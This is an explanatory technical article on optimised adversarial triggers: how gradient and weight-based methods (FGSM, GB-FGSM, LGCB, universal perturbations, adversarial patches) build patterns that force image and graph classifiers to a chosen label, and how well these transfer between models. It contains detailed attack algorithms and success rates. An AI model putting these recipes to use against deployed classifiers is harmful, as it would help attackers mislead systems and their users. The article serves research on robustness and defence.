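# Why optimised adversarial triggers transfer between models, and whether training against them stops it

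## What an optimised trigger is, and what it means for one to transfer

An optimised trigger is a fixed pattern that makes a trained classifier give many different inputs the same label, which the attacker chose in advance. The attacker computes the pattern from a model's weights or gradients, without altering the model. In images, the pattern is a faint overlay or a small patch. In a graph (a set of items with links between them), it can be a single extra item. A trigger built on one model often works on others too, including models whose weights the attacker never saw, which researchers call transfer.

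One example uses Cora, a common test graph of machine-learning papers. Each node is a paper, each link is a citation, and a model has to sort the papers into seven subjects. In *Neighboring Backdoor Attacks on Graph Convolutional Network*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2022) added one fake paper to this graph. The fake paper has no text, only a list of words that the attacker picked with the help of a trained model. When it is linked to a real paper, the model usually moves the real paper to the attacker's chosen subject, called the target label. Removing the link restores the old label. The same fake paper works on almost any real paper in the graph. Chen and colleagues also picked the words on one model and tested the fake paper on another, without using the second model's weights. With 100 words, it still moved between 74 and 98 per cent of papers, depending on the subject.

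### From the loss to a damaging change

Training adjusts a model's weights to lower a loss, a number that is large when the model gives the right label a low probability. Write the loss as $J(\theta, x, y)$, where $\theta$ is the weights, $x$ the input and $y$ the label. Training follows the gradient of $J$ with respect to $\theta$. An attacker keeps $\theta$ fixed and takes the gradient with respect to $x$ instead. This gradient has one number for each pixel or word, giving the rate at which the loss rises as that entry increases. Backpropagation, which computes the gradients used in training, computes this one just as efficiently.

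Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into an attack that fits on one line, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

$$\eta = \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here $\eta$ is the change to add to the input, $\nabla_x J$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and $\mathrm{sign}$ replaces each of its entries with $+1$, $-1$ or $0$. The number $\epsilon$ is the most that any one entry may change. Every pixel therefore moves by $\epsilon$, up or down, whichever raises the loss. If the loss were exactly linear around $x$, no other change within the same limit could do more harm, because the rise in the loss is the sum of each entry's change times its gradient, and each term is largest when the two signs agree. An attacker who wants a particular label $t$ puts $t$ in the place of $y$ and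 subtracts the change, which lowers the loss for $t$:

$$x' = x - \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, t)\big)$$

Small changes to the input can have a large effect because there are many of them and their effects add up. Suppose a model's score is a weighted sum of $n$ inputs and the weights have average size $m$. The FGSM change then raises the score by $\epsilon m n$. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so if $m = 0.1$, changing each value by at most $\epsilon = 0.01$ raises the score by about 3. Random noise of the same size leaves the score unchanged on average, because its positive and negative effects cancel. On handwritten digits, with pixel values between 0 and 1 and $\epsilon = 0.25$, Goodfellow and colleagues raised the error rate of a shallow linear classifier to 99.9 per cent and that of a deeper network to 89.4 per cent.

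They took such results as a sign that neural networks are, in effect, too linear, but that interpretation has not held up well. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested it and found that the straight line from a clean image to its FGSM version crosses many of the network's linear pieces, usually more than a line in a random direction does. FGSM works anyway, so its success is weak evidence for the linear account. The original explanation of transfer also relied on that account.

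A further difficulty is that a word in a paper is either present or absent, so it can't change by a hundredth as a pixel can. Chen and colleagues handled this with GB-FGSM, a version of FGSM that adds one word at a time.

### How a graph convolutional network labels a paper

The model in the Cora example is a graph convolutional network (GCN), a design that Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, introduced for exactly this kind of task. Each paper starts out as a row of 1,433 zeros and ones, one for each word in a fixed vocabulary, with a 1 where the word occurs. The network averages each paper's row with the rows of its neighbours, multiplies the result by a table of weights, and sets any negative numbers to zero. Then it averages over neighbours once more and multiplies by a second table of weights, which leaves seven scores per paper,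 one for each subject. In symbols:

$$Z = \mathrm{softmax}\big(S \, \mathrm{ReLU}(S X W_0) \, W_1\big)$$

$X$ holds the word rows, and $W_0$ and $W_1$ are the trained weights. $\mathrm{ReLU}$ sets negatives to zero, and $\mathrm{softmax}$ turns scores into probabilities. Multiplying by $S$, the normalised adjacency matrix, does the averaging. Each paper counts as linked to itself, and $d_i$ is the number of links paper $i$ has, including that one. The entry of $S$ for papers $i$ and $j$ is $1/\sqrt{d_i d_j}$ if they share a link and 0 otherwise. Because the averaging happens twice, a paper's scores depend on papers up to two links away.

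The model's accuracy depends heavily on neighbours, and the attacker exploits this dependence. With 20 labelled papers per subject, Kipf and Welling measured 81.5 per cent accuracy on Cora, compared with 55.1 per cent for a network that used only each paper's own words.

Suppose a paper has three real neighbours, each with three links, and we attach a fake paper that has no other links. The real paper now has $d = 5$ and the fake one $d = 2$. In the first round of averaging, the fake paper gets a weight of $1/\sqrt{5 \times 2}$, about 0.32, while the paper's own words get 0.20 and each real neighbour gets 0.22. The fake paper outweighs the real one because it has so few links. Over both rounds, ignoring the ReLU and assuming that the neighbours share no links with one another, the weights are 0.29 for the paper, 0.22 for the fake and 0.10 for each real neighbour.

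The attacker can fill the fake paper's abstract with words that all favour the target label, whereas a real abstract is full of words that fit several subjects. Each of the attacker's words raises the target label's margin, which is the model's score for that label minus its score for another. Once the margin is positive against every other label, the prediction flips. Well-connected papers are harder to flip because the fake paper has less weight among their links. For a paper with 100 real links, its first-round weight drops to 0.07. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, nodes with many links needed triggers with more words.

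### Single-input perturbations, optimised triggers and planted triggers

The FGSM formula contains the input $x$, so it computes a change for that particular input. Even a perturbation computed for one input can transfer to another model. Goodfellow and colleagues took digits that their deep network got wrong after an FGSM change and tested a shallow linear classifier on them. It gave the same wrong answer 54.6 per cent of the time. They also remarked that the direction of the change matters more than the starting point, and that a perturbation made for one image therefore tends to work on others.

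To make an optimised trigger, an attacker searches for one pattern that works across many inputs, and can then apply it to each new input without another search. The closest equivalent in the image literature is the universal adversarial perturbation. Its usual definition counts any change of label as a success, which is easier to achieve than forcing a label chosen in advance.

A planted trigger, usually called a backdoor, works differently. In the attack described by Yang, Li and Li (2024) in *Graph Neural Backdoor*, the attacker adds a pattern to a fraction of the training examples and changes their labels to the target label. When the victim trains a model on this data, the model learns to associate the pattern with that label. The attacker can then add the pattern to a new input and get the target label. *SoK* (2025), a review of backdoor defences, describes a subtler variety in which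 the poisoned examples keep their true labels. In either case the pattern needs no special relation to any model's gradients, and even a plain black square works if it appears often enough in the training data.

Wang and Zhao (2025), in *BackWeak*, suggest telling the two kinds of trigger apart by applying the pattern to a model that nobody has tampered with. A planted trigger should have almost no effect on such a model, whereas a universal perturbation works on it by definition. Published names do not always match this distinction. Wang and Zhao list several attacks, including PatchBackdoor and BadMerging, whose patterns resemble universal perturbations, and they consider it debatable whether these are backdoors. The fake Cora paper also calls its attack a backdoor, but the attack poisons no training data and changes no weights, so it is an optimised trigger.

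The distinction matters because planted triggers carry over to other architectures when each network learns the trigger from the same poisoned data. In *Unnoticeable Backdoor Attacks on Graph Neural Networks*, Dai, Lin and colleagues (2023) attached small clusters of fake nodes to ten papers in Cora's training graph and gave those papers the target label. They then trained three types of graph network on the poisoned graph, and the triggers succeeded about 97 per cent of the time on average. They also tested an older attack, which uses random clusters instead of optimised ones, on a citation graph of 169,343 papers. Raising the number of poisoned papers from 80 to 2,400 increased that attack's success rate from 0.06 to 75.5 per cent.

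Image experiments suggest the same thing. *LADDER* (2024) reports that planted triggers have high success rates across four quite different architectures, and attributes this to each victim model training on data that contains the trigger. *Generalization Bound and New Algorithm for Clean-Label Backdoor Attack* (2024) finds that the same triggers work on three architectures, but that a trigger made for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, doesn't work on CIFAR-100, a related set with a hundred classes.

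Planted and optimised triggers differ in whether the victim model met such patterns in training. Gradients don't distinguish them, because planted triggers can be made with gradients too. Dai and colleagues, for example, planted clusters from a generator that they had trained against a GCN and that produced a different cluster for each node. The victim of an optimised trigger has never seen it, and its developers may have trained it on clean data, so if the trigger works, something other than exposure in training must explain why.

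### What counts as transfer

The surrogate is the model on which the attacker builds the trigger, and the victim is the model on which the attacker uses it. A trigger transfers if it succeeds on a victim other than the surrogate. In a white-box attack, the attacker can read the victim's weights, so the victim can serve as its own surrogate. In a black-box attack, the attacker cannot read those weights, and instead trains a surrogate, builds the trigger on it, and hopes the trigger also works on the victim.

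*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Graph Neural Networks* (Dai, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) notes that a black-box attacker often still has part or all of the graph. In the Cora example, the black-box attacker had the victim's dataset. The surrogates differed from the victim in their random starting weights, data split and layers, but they were trained on the same papers and links. Chen and colleagues left other types of graph network for later work. Their result does show transfer, but only between closely related models, and it doesn't show how much of the effect comes from the shared data.

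Every trigger has a budget, a limit on its size. For a fake paper, this is the number of words switched on. For an image, it is the largest change to any pixel, or the area of a patch. Almost any attack looks strong with a large enough budget, so results from different budgets are hard to compare.

The success rate is the share of inputs that receive the target label once the trigger is in place, counting only inputs that did not have that label before. *SoK* instead defines the rate over all inputs that carry the trigger, so on a task with three equally common labels, a trigger with no effect could score about 33 per cent. For transfer, the useful comparison is between the success rate on the victim and the rate on the surrogate at the same budget.

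The first question about transfer is what two separately trained models have in common that lets a pattern computed from one model's weights change the other's predictions. The second is whether training can prevent this. A defender can add a term to the training loss that grows whenever a trigger changes the model's output (a trigger-response penalty), or can train on triggered inputs with their correct labels. Either method produces a hardened model. Early results with single-input perturbations were promising. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on FGSM examples, and its error on perturbations computed from an ordinary network was 19.6 per cent, compared with 89.4 per cent for the ordinary network under attack. But both the training examples and the test perturbations were generated with FGSM. A test of this sort cannot show whether a hardened model has lost the weakness that triggers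 exploit or has only learned to ignore the kind of trigger it trained on.

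## How gradients are turned into a trigger

The fake paper in the Cora example starts with no words. The attacker links it to real papers, works out how much each word in the vocabulary would push the model towards the target label, and switches words on until the budget runs out. Chen and colleagues compared four ways of choosing the words. Three of them, GB-FGSM, GB-PGD and GB-IG, use gradients (GB means gradient-based backdoor). The fourth, linear graph convolution backdoor (LGCB), needs only the model's weights. Attackers build universal perturbations and patches for image classifiers in much the same way, but change pixels instead of words.

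### Why one FGSM step is not enough

No value of FGSM's step size $\epsilon$ works well for an empty fake paper. Below 1, the step gives words fractional values. At 1, it adds every word whose gradient favours the target label, however slightly, which can be hundreds of Cora's 1,433 words.

The words with the largest gradients on the empty fake paper may not make the best trigger, because the ranking of the words changes as the trigger fills up. Each gradient gives the effect of adding a tiny amount of a word, and the ReLU can make the effect of the whole word quite different. While the paper is empty, the ReLU blocks negative sums inside the network, so a word's contribution to those sums is missing from its gradient. Once other words push a sum above zero, contributions to it start to count.

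### Adding one word at a time

GB-FGSM gets round this by recomputing the gradient after every word:

1. Start with a fake paper whose word entries are all 0.
2. Link a copy of it to each training paper.
3. For each word, compute how fast the target label's margin would rise, on average over these papers, if the word's entry increased.
4. Ignore (mask) the words that are already on, and switch on the one with the largest value among the rest.
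5. Go back to step 3 with the updated fake paper, and stop after $q$ words, where $q$ is the budget.

Averaging over papers in step 3 produces a trigger rather than a perturbation for one paper. A word that helps with papers on one subject but hurts with papers on another has a small average, so words that help with almost all papers rank above it.

With seven subjects, the target label has six margins, one against each other label, and the attacker has to combine them. The formulas that Chen and colleagues print don't settle how, because their signs conflict: GB-FGSM climbs the gradient of a loss that GB-PGD descends. GreatX, a code library that implements the attack, raises the logarithm of the target label's probability, averaged over all papers in the graph. Write $h_c$ for the model's score for label $c$, $p_c$ for its probability, $t$ for the target label and $x_i$ for the fake paper's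 entry for word $i$. For a single paper, the gradient is then

$$\frac{\partial \ln p_t}{\partial x_i} = \sum_{c \neq t} p_c \, \frac{\partial (h_t - h_c)}{\partial x_i}$$

Each term is the rate at which the target label's margin over one other label rises, weighted by the probability of that other label. When the model already gives a paper the target label with near certainty, the other probabilities are close to zero, so the paper barely affects the choice of the next word. The search therefore concentrates on papers to which the model does not yet give the target label, and on the other labels that are still probable for those papers.

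*A Targeted Universal Attack on Graph Convolutional Network* (Dai, Zhu and Luo, 2020) used nearly the same loop earlier. It attached empty fake papers to a few real papers that already had the target label. It then repeatedly summed the gradient over a random set of papers with other labels and switched on the best word. The objective was the target label's probability minus that of each paper's current label. To attack a new paper, Dai and colleagues linked it to the real papers, so the fake papers were two links away and their words reached it in the network's second round of averaging. With three real papers and six fake ones, the attack moved about 83 per cent of papers to the target label, on average over three datasets. Chen and colleagues use one fake paper and link it directly to the paper under attack, which gives its words a shorter path.

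### Reading the trigger off the weights

LGCB does away with the search. If we drop the ReLU, the two rounds of averaging and the two tables of weights collapse into one of each:

$$H = S^2 X W, \qquad W = W_0 W_1$$

$H$ holds the scores. On Cora, $W$ has 1,433 rows and seven columns, and its entry $W_{ic}$ is the weight of word $i$ as evidence for label $c$. A paper's score for a label is now a weighted sum over the words of the papers around it, including the fake one.

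Let $a_v$ be the weight of the fake paper in this sum for a real paper $v$. (It was 0.22 in the earlier example of a paper with three neighbours.) The fake paper's words raise the margin of the target label $t$ over another label $c$ by

$$a_v \sum_i x_i \, (W_{it} - W_{ic})$$

Chen and colleagues add up these margins over all the labels, so each word gets a single score for its preference for the target:

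$$r_i = \sum_{c} (W_{it} - W_{ic})$$

The attacker wants the $q$ words that make $a_v \sum_i x_i r_i$ as large as possible. Each word contributes independently, so the attacker can sort the words by $r_i$ and take the top $q$.

The attacked paper appears in this expression only through $a_v$. Since $a_v$ is positive, it scales all the word scores by the same factor without changing their order. The best trigger is therefore the same for every paper, and the attacker can compute it without the graph. Whether the trigger succeeds still depends on the real papers' words and links, which set the margin it has to overcome and the weight it gets.

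Adding up the margins is a shortcut that can overrate a word, though. Suppose a word has weight 1 for the target label, weight 1 for one rival and weight 0 for the other five subjects. Its score is 5, yet it does nothing to help the target beat that rival. GB-FGSM's gradient would reflect this once that rival became the main competitor, because the rival's probability would then dominate it. With only two labels, there is only one margin, so this problem doesn't arise.

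*Scalable Attack on Graph Data by Injecting Vicious Nodes* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2020) had already used the linear model to derive an approximate closed-form solution for fake nodes. It targeted one node at a time and measured that node's margin from its current label, so each attack needed a new calculation. LGCB fixes the target label and adds up over the others, which turns the same algebra into a trigger that works across the graph.

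### A worked example with two labels

Take a model with two labels and a vocabulary of six words, and call it surrogate A. Each score below is the amount by which a word raises the target label's margin, before we multiply by the fake paper's weight:

| Word | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score in surrogate A | 3.0 | 2.5 | 0.4 | −0.2 | −1.0 | 0.1 |

The attacker may switch on two words. The fake paper has a weight of 0.2 in the attacked paper's average, and the target label trails by 0.6, so this is the clean margin to overcome. LGCB takes words 1 and 2, which shift the margin by

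$$0.2 \times (3.0 + 2.5) = 1.1$$

This exceeds 0.6 by 0.5, so the label flips. Word 1 alone would shift the margin by exactly 0.6 and leave the two labels tied. Words 2 and 3 would shift it by 0.58, just short of a tie.

GB-FGSM finds the same trigger here. It switches on word 1, masks it, computes the gradient again and switches on word 2. Without a ReLU, the gradient does not change between these two steps. A single FGSM step with $\epsilon = 1$ would instead switch on words 1, 2, 3 and 6, twice the budget, because the sign function maps scores of 0.1 and 3.0 both to 1.

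If the attacked paper is better connected, the fake paper might have a weight of only 0.1. Words 1 and 2 are still the best pair, but they shift the margin by only 0.55, so a paper with the same 0.6 to overcome keeps its label. These scores come from surrogate A, and the margin will shift by a different amount in a victim model that scores the two words differently.

### Two more gradient searches, and how the four compare

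GB-PGD, the second gradient method, allows fractions of words during the search and removes them at the end. Chen and colleagues adapted it from *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks* (2019), which uses the same technique to choose which links of a graph to change. Each word entry can take any value from 0 to 1. The attacker makes 100 small gradient steps and, whenever the entries add up to more than $q$, lowers them all by the same amount (stopping at 0) until they no longer do. The attacker then uses the final values as probabilities to draw 20 random triggers, discards any with more than $q$ words, and keeps the one that works best. On Cora, GB-PGD matches GB-FGSM to within a percentage point for every label but takes about eight times as long at 100 words.

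GB-IG uses integrated gradients because the gradient at a single point poorly predicts the effect of switching a 0 to a 1. *Adversarial Examples on Graph Data* (2019) had applied them to graphs for much the same reason. The attacker computes gradients at 10 to 100 evenly spaced points between the empty paper and a paper containing every word, averages them, and selects the top $q$ words all at once. The method is fast, but its triggers are the weakest of the four, probably because most of those points contain a large fraction of every word in the vocabulary and so lie far from any trigger the attacker could use.

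Chen and colleagues tested all four methods in the white-box setting on a two-layer GCN. The success rates below are for Cora. The first two columns average over the seven target labels, and the third is for the label that was hardest to reach.

| Method | 50 words | 100 words | Hardest label, 100 words | Time on Cora, 100 words | Time on BlogCatalog, 400 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GB-FGSM | 87% | 96% | 89% | 0.41 s | 11.9 s |
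| GB-PGD | 87% | 96% | 89% | 3.2 s | 6.0 s |
| GB-IG | 85% | 94% | 80% | 0.07 s | 0.65 s |
| LGCB | 86% | 96% | 87% | 0.001 s | 0.001 s |

LGCB comes within about a point of the best methods on average, although it ignores both the ReLU and the graph. This suggests that, for choosing words, this GCN behaves almost like a linear model. The GCN has only one layer of ReLUs, so the result is weak evidence about deeper networks. GB-FGSM needs a new pass through the whole graph for each word, so its running time doubles when the budget doubles, whereas LGCB multiplies two tables and sorts a list.

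The number of words an attacker needs varies widely between graphs. On PubMed, a citation graph with three subjects and a vocabulary of 500 words, GB-FGSM moved between 71 and 89 per cent of papers with a single word, depending on the target label, and at least 98 per cent with ten. On BlogCatalog, a social network, 200 keywords moved between 83 and 95 per cent of users. BlogCatalog users have about 66 links each, compared with four for papers in Cora, so a fake user makes up a much smaller share of the neighbourhood average. An attacker can compensate by adding links. In a separate Cora test, triggers that moved 46 to 60 per cent of papers when linked only to the attacked paper moved 66 to 87 per cent when linked to its neighbours as well.

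A fake paper with 100 well-chosen words may look odd to anyone who reads them. Chen and colleagues therefore tried a filter that allows only words that occur somewhere in the graph together with one of the attacked paper's own words, and the attack was not significantly less successful. But because the filter depends on the attacked paper, the word list can change from one paper to the next and is no longer a single fixed trigger.

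Using one trigger for all papers seems to reduce the attacker's success rate very little. In *Single Node Injection Attack against Graph Neural Networks*, Tao, Cao and colleagues (2021) ran a new optimisation for every node they attacked, adding one fake node with one link each time. They caused errors on 95 per cent of papers in Citeseer, another citation graph, and on nearly all nodes in two larger graphs. The comparison with a fixed trigger is rough, since the graphs differ and they counted any wrong label as a success. But a fixed trigger reaches similar rates while forcing a particular label, and attacking another paper takes only a new link.

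### Universal perturbations for images

Attackers also optimise one pattern over many inputs when the inputs are images. The search is easier with pixels because a pixel can change by a small amount and a later step can undo an earlier one, whereas GB-FGSM never switches a word off once it has switched it on.

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, built the first such patterns by going through a set of images one at a time. They began with a blank pattern $v$. If adding $v$ to an image $x_i$ left the model's label as it was, they looked for the smallest extra change that would push the image over the nearest boundary between two labels:

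$$\Delta v_i = \arg\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{such that} \quad k(x_i + v + r) \neq k(x_i)$$

Here $k(x)$ is the label the model gives to $x$, and $\|r\|_2$ is the length of the change $r$. The algorithm added $\Delta v_i$ to $v$, trimmed any pixel change that exceeded the budget, and moved to the next image. After several passes over the set, the pattern changed the labels of most of the images.

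With a budget of 10 on the usual pixel scale of 0 to 255, the pattern is nearly invisible. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed a pattern for each of six networks from 10,000 pictures in ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and tested it on 50,000 others. The patterns changed 78 to 94 per cent of the labels, depending on the network. On GoogLeNet, one of the six, a pattern computed from only 500 pictures, fewer than one per class, still changed over 30 per cent of the labels.

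Shuffling the pictures produced patterns that pointed in almost unrelated directions, yet all of them worked. A network therefore has many good triggers rather than a single weakness. The network also assigned most of the altered pictures to a small number of classes, even though the attack had no target label.

*Simple iterative method for generating targeted universal adversarial perturbations* (Hirano and Takemoto, 2019) lets the attacker choose the class in advance. It replaces the push over the nearest boundary with an FGSM step towards the target label, and keeps the updated pattern only if the model then gives the current picture that label. This is the closest image counterpart of GB-FGSM, but it processes one picture at a time instead of averaging over all of them.

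On ImageNet, Hirano and Takemoto tried golf ball, broccoli and stone wall as target labels. With a pattern 8 per cent as large as a typical picture (measured by the square root of the summed squares of the pixel values), the success rate on new pictures ranged from 59 to 91 per cent across three networks. Random patterns of the same size succeeded less than 1 per cent of the time. On CIFAR-10, a pattern of 5 per cent raised the success rate above 80 per cent. These rates include pictures that already belonged to the target class, which make up about 10 per cent of CIFAR-10 because its ten classes are equally common.

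### Optimising over batches of images

Going through pictures singly is slow, and nothing guarantees that the pushes will settle into a pattern that suits them all. Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Adversarial Training*, turned the search into ordinary optimisation. They looked for the pattern $\delta$ that makes the average loss over $N$ pictures as large as possible within the budget:

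$$\max_{|\delta| \leq \epsilon} \; \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \min\big(J(\theta, x_i + \delta, y_i), \, \beta\big)$$

They computed the gradient on a small batch of pictures, moved $\delta$ a little in the direction of the gradient's sign, trimmed it to the budget, and repeated this with the next batch. To make the model predict a chosen label $t$, an attacker would minimise the loss for $t$ instead. The loss has no upper limit, so without the cap $\beta$ the optimiser could raise the average by making the model wildly wrong about a single picture, when the attacker wants it to be slightly wrong about many.

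On VGG-16, a standard image network, this pattern cut accuracy from 71 to 23 per cent, while the earlier method lowered it to 36 per cent with the same 5,000 pictures and number of passes. The new method was 13 times faster on average across the two networks compared.

Taking the sign of each batch's gradient can also make updates cancel when they shouldn't, as *Enhancing Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation through Gradient Aggregation* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) showed with a small example. The gradients for two pixels are −0.01 and 0.70 on one batch, and 1.00 and −0.01 on the next. The gradients for each pixel sum to a positive number, so both pixels should be raised. But their signs are −1 and +1, then +1 and −1, so the two steps cancel and neither pixel changes. Liu and colleagues therefore summed the gradients from many small batches before taking the sign. GB-FGSM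 avoids the problem because it ranks words by the size of an average gradient, without reducing each gradient to its sign.

With this change, patterns altered an average of 96 per cent of ImageNet labels across five networks, up from 82 per cent for the 2016 method at the same budget. Most of that gain came before 2023, from other changes to the loss and the optimiser. *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) also averages 96 per cent, so there is little room for improvement when the attacker can read the victim's weights and has plenty of pictures.

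Before each update of the pattern, Zhang, Xu and colleagues slightly adjust the surrogate's weights, and then the pictures, so that the model becomes more confident in its original labels. The pattern must also work on these harder cases, which makes it depend less on the exact weights of one network. When only 500 pictures were available, this raised the share of altered labels by about 12 per cent on average compared with the best earlier method.

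An attacker may not need pictures from the victim's training set. In *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020) built targeted patterns from unrelated images and got results comparable to methods that used the original data. They found that the pattern dominates the model's output, while the picture underneath acts more like noise. LGCB uses no inputs at all, which works only because a GCN without its ReLU reduces to a single table.

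Much of this work used networks from the early to mid-2010s. *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) applies the same kind of construction to CLIP, a family of models that match images with text. With CLIP, the attacker can describe the target in words instead of choosing from a fixed list of classes.

### Adversarial patches

A patch lifts the limit on how far each pixel may change and restricts the area instead. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, made round stickers that cause image classifiers to report a toaster. For a patch $p$, let $A(p, x, l, s)$ be the picture $x$ with the patch pasted over it at place $l$, after a rotation and change of size $s$. They searched for the patch that maximises

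$$\mathbb{E}_{x, l, s}\big[\ln \Pr(t \mid A(p, x, l, s))\big]$$

which is the logarithm of the target label's probability, averaged over random pictures, places, angles and sizes. GreatX raises the same quantity for graphs, with an average over papers. The extra averages matter because an attacker who puts a sticker on a table can't control where it will appear in the camera's view.

In one test, VGG-16 classified a photograph of a banana on a table as a banana with 97 per cent confidence. With the printed sticker next to the banana, it classified the image as a toaster with 99 per cent confidence. A photograph of a real toaster pasted in at the same size worked much less well, so the sticker's effect doesn't come only from resembling a toaster. Brown and colleagues suggest that because the network must give one label to a scene with several objects, it learns to pick out the most conspicuous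 one, and an optimised patch can be more conspicuous than any real object.

The fake Cora paper is more like a patch than a faint overlay. In both cases, the attacker fills one small item with the strongest evidence the budget allows and leaves the rest of the input unchanged, except for what a patch covers. We can write down how much weight that item gets in the GCN, but in an image network the weight depends on the whole picture and on many layers of processing.

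Brown and colleagues optimised the sticker on five networks at once. A pattern that exploits a quirk of just one network scores badly on the other four, so the search favours patterns that work on all of them.

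## How often triggers work on models they were not built on

An attacker who has no access to the victim network might optimise a sticker on five surrogate networks, but needs it to work on the victim too. Published success rates range from almost 0 to almost 100 per cent, depending on the data, the target label, the budget and how closely the surrogates resemble the victim.

### Measuring transfer

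Researchers usually present transfer results as a grid, with a row for each surrogate and a column for each victim. Each cell gives the success rate of a trigger built on the row's model and used on the column's model. The diagonal cells, where the two are the same model, give the white-box rates, and the other cells measure transfer.

The grid has to cover both directions, because transfer is not always symmetric. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) measured how often perturbations built for single images transferred between Inception-v3, a convolutional network, which scans a picture with small filters, and ViT-B/16, a transformer, which cuts the picture into squares and relates them to one another. Perturbations built on Inception-v3 worked much less often on ViT-B/16 than those built on ViT-B/16 did on Inception-v3. Testing only one direction would have given a misleading idea of how much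 the two networks have in common.

A transfer rate is hard to interpret without two other rates for the same victim and budget. The first is the white-box rate, which shows roughly how well an attacker could do with the victim's weights. The second is the rate for a random trigger, because even a fake node with random contents takes weight away from a node's real neighbours, and that alone will change some labels. To measure this effect, Tao and colleagues gave their fake node the contents of a randomly chosen real one. It did little damage. Across three graphs and three types of network, the models mislabelled 8 to 30 per cent of nodes with the fake node and 7 to 24 per cent without it.

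With all three rates, we can work out how much of the white-box effect survives the move to another model:

$$\text{share carried over} = \frac{T - R}{W - R}$$

$T$ is the transfer rate, $W$ the white-box rate and $R$ the rate for a random trigger. If these are 60, 90 and 10 per cent, the share carried over is (60 − 10)/(90 − 10), or about 63 per cent.

### The black-box test of GB-FGSM

In the black-box test by Chen and colleagues, the surrogates were trained on the same dataset as the victim, but with different starting weights, a different data split and different layers. The table shows GB-FGSM's success rates, averaged over five runs, with the white-box rates in brackets.

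| Target label | BlogCatalog, 200 keywords | BlogCatalog, 400 keywords | Cora, 50 words | Cora, 100 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% (95%) | 75% (99%) | 78% (90%) | 91% (97%) |
| 2 | 45% (95%) | 66% (99%) | 90% (93%) | 92% (97%) |
| 3 | 44% (89%) | 59% (97%) | 91% (97%) | 98% (99%) |
| 4 | 77% (94%) | 89% (99%) | 83% (85%) | 95% (96%) |
| 5 | 52% (85%) | 72% (95%) | 71% (84%) | 91% (96%) |
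| 6 | 59% (93%) | 74% (98%) | 51% (64%) | 74% (86%) |
| 7 | – | – | 70% (91%) | 88% (98%) |
| Average | 55% (92%) | 73% (98%) | 76% (86%) | 90% (96%) |

(The Cora figures for label 2 with 100 words may be wrong. For three of the four attack methods, they match figures for label 1 to the second decimal place, which looks like a copying error.)

Without the victim model's weights, the attack's success rate falls by 37 percentage points on BlogCatalog with 200 keywords and by 10 points on Cora with 50 words. At these budgets, the white-box success rate is lower on Cora than on BlogCatalog, so the smaller drop isn't simply because Cora is easier to attack. The drop may be larger on BlogCatalog because it has 8,189 keywords and only about 520 training users, which makes models trained on different users more likely to differ in which keywords affect their predictions.

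A larger budget makes up for some of the loss. On Cora, a black-box attacker with 100 words does slightly better than a white-box attacker with 50. On BlogCatalog, a black-box attacker with 400 keywords is still 19 points behind a white-box attacker with 200.

How well a trigger transfers depends heavily on its target label, and the white-box success rate is a poor guide to which labels will transfer. On BlogCatalog, triggers for labels 2 and 4 both succeed about 95 per cent of the time on the model they were built on, but on the victim model one falls to 45 per cent and the other only to 77. On Cora with 50 words, the success rate drops by 22 percentage points for label 7 and by 2 for label 4. Two of the other attack methods did marginally better on the victim than in the white-box test for label 4. Chen and colleagues attribute the variation to the dataset and to how its features correlate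 with its labels.

By contrast, the attack method hardly matters, and a more careful search on the surrogate barely improves success on the victim. Averaged over target labels, the four methods succeed on 53 to 57 per cent of BlogCatalog users with 200 keywords, and on 88 to 90 per cent of Cora papers with 100 words. LGCB, which ignores the ReLU and the graph, has the highest average on BlogCatalog, though by less than two points.

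Chen and colleagues didn't test random triggers in this experiment, so we can't calculate what share of the triggers' effect carried over, although Tao and colleagues' control suggests that random words would achieve little. They also changed the starting weights, the data split and the layers all at once, so we can't tell which change weakened the attack most. Every model was a GCN, so the results don't cover two other common designs: graph attention networks (GATs), which learn how much weight to give each neighbour, and GraphSAGE, which handles a node's own features separately from those of its neighbours.

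### Other types of graph network

Tao and colleagues tested transfer between designs. They trained a network, G-NIA, to produce a fake node for any node under attack, about 500 times faster than a fresh search. They built the fake nodes with a GCN as the surrogate and used them on a GAT and on APPNP, a design that spreads information over more than two steps. The table shows the share of nodes that each victim mislabelled.

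| Graph | Victim | No fake node | Fake node built on a GCN | Fake node built on the victim's own type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | GAT | 8% | 95% | over 91% |
| Reddit | APPNP | 7% | 100% | over 91% |
| ogbn-products | GAT | 24% | 95% | over 91% |
| ogbn-products | APPNP | 19% | 99% | over 91% |
| Citeseer | GAT | 21% | 36% | 74% |
| Citeseer | APPNP | 20% | 29% | 41% |

On the Reddit and Amazon graphs, a trigger works almost as well on a model with a different design from the one it was built on. On the Citeseer graph, it loses most of its effect. The limits on the attacker probably explain much of this difference. Reddit posts and Amazon products have continuous features, and the attacker could set every feature to any value within the range found in the graph. In Citeseer, each feature records only whether a paper contains a given word, and the attacker's fake paper could have only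 as many words as an average real one.

Poor transfer only partly explains the low rate for APPNP on Citeseer, because a fake node built on APPNP itself does not work well either. If we take the error rate without a fake node as a rough baseline, the transferred trigger keeps about 42 per cent of its white-box effect on APPNP and about 29 per cent on GAT. It therefore transfers better to APPNP than to GAT, even though it fools APPNP less often.

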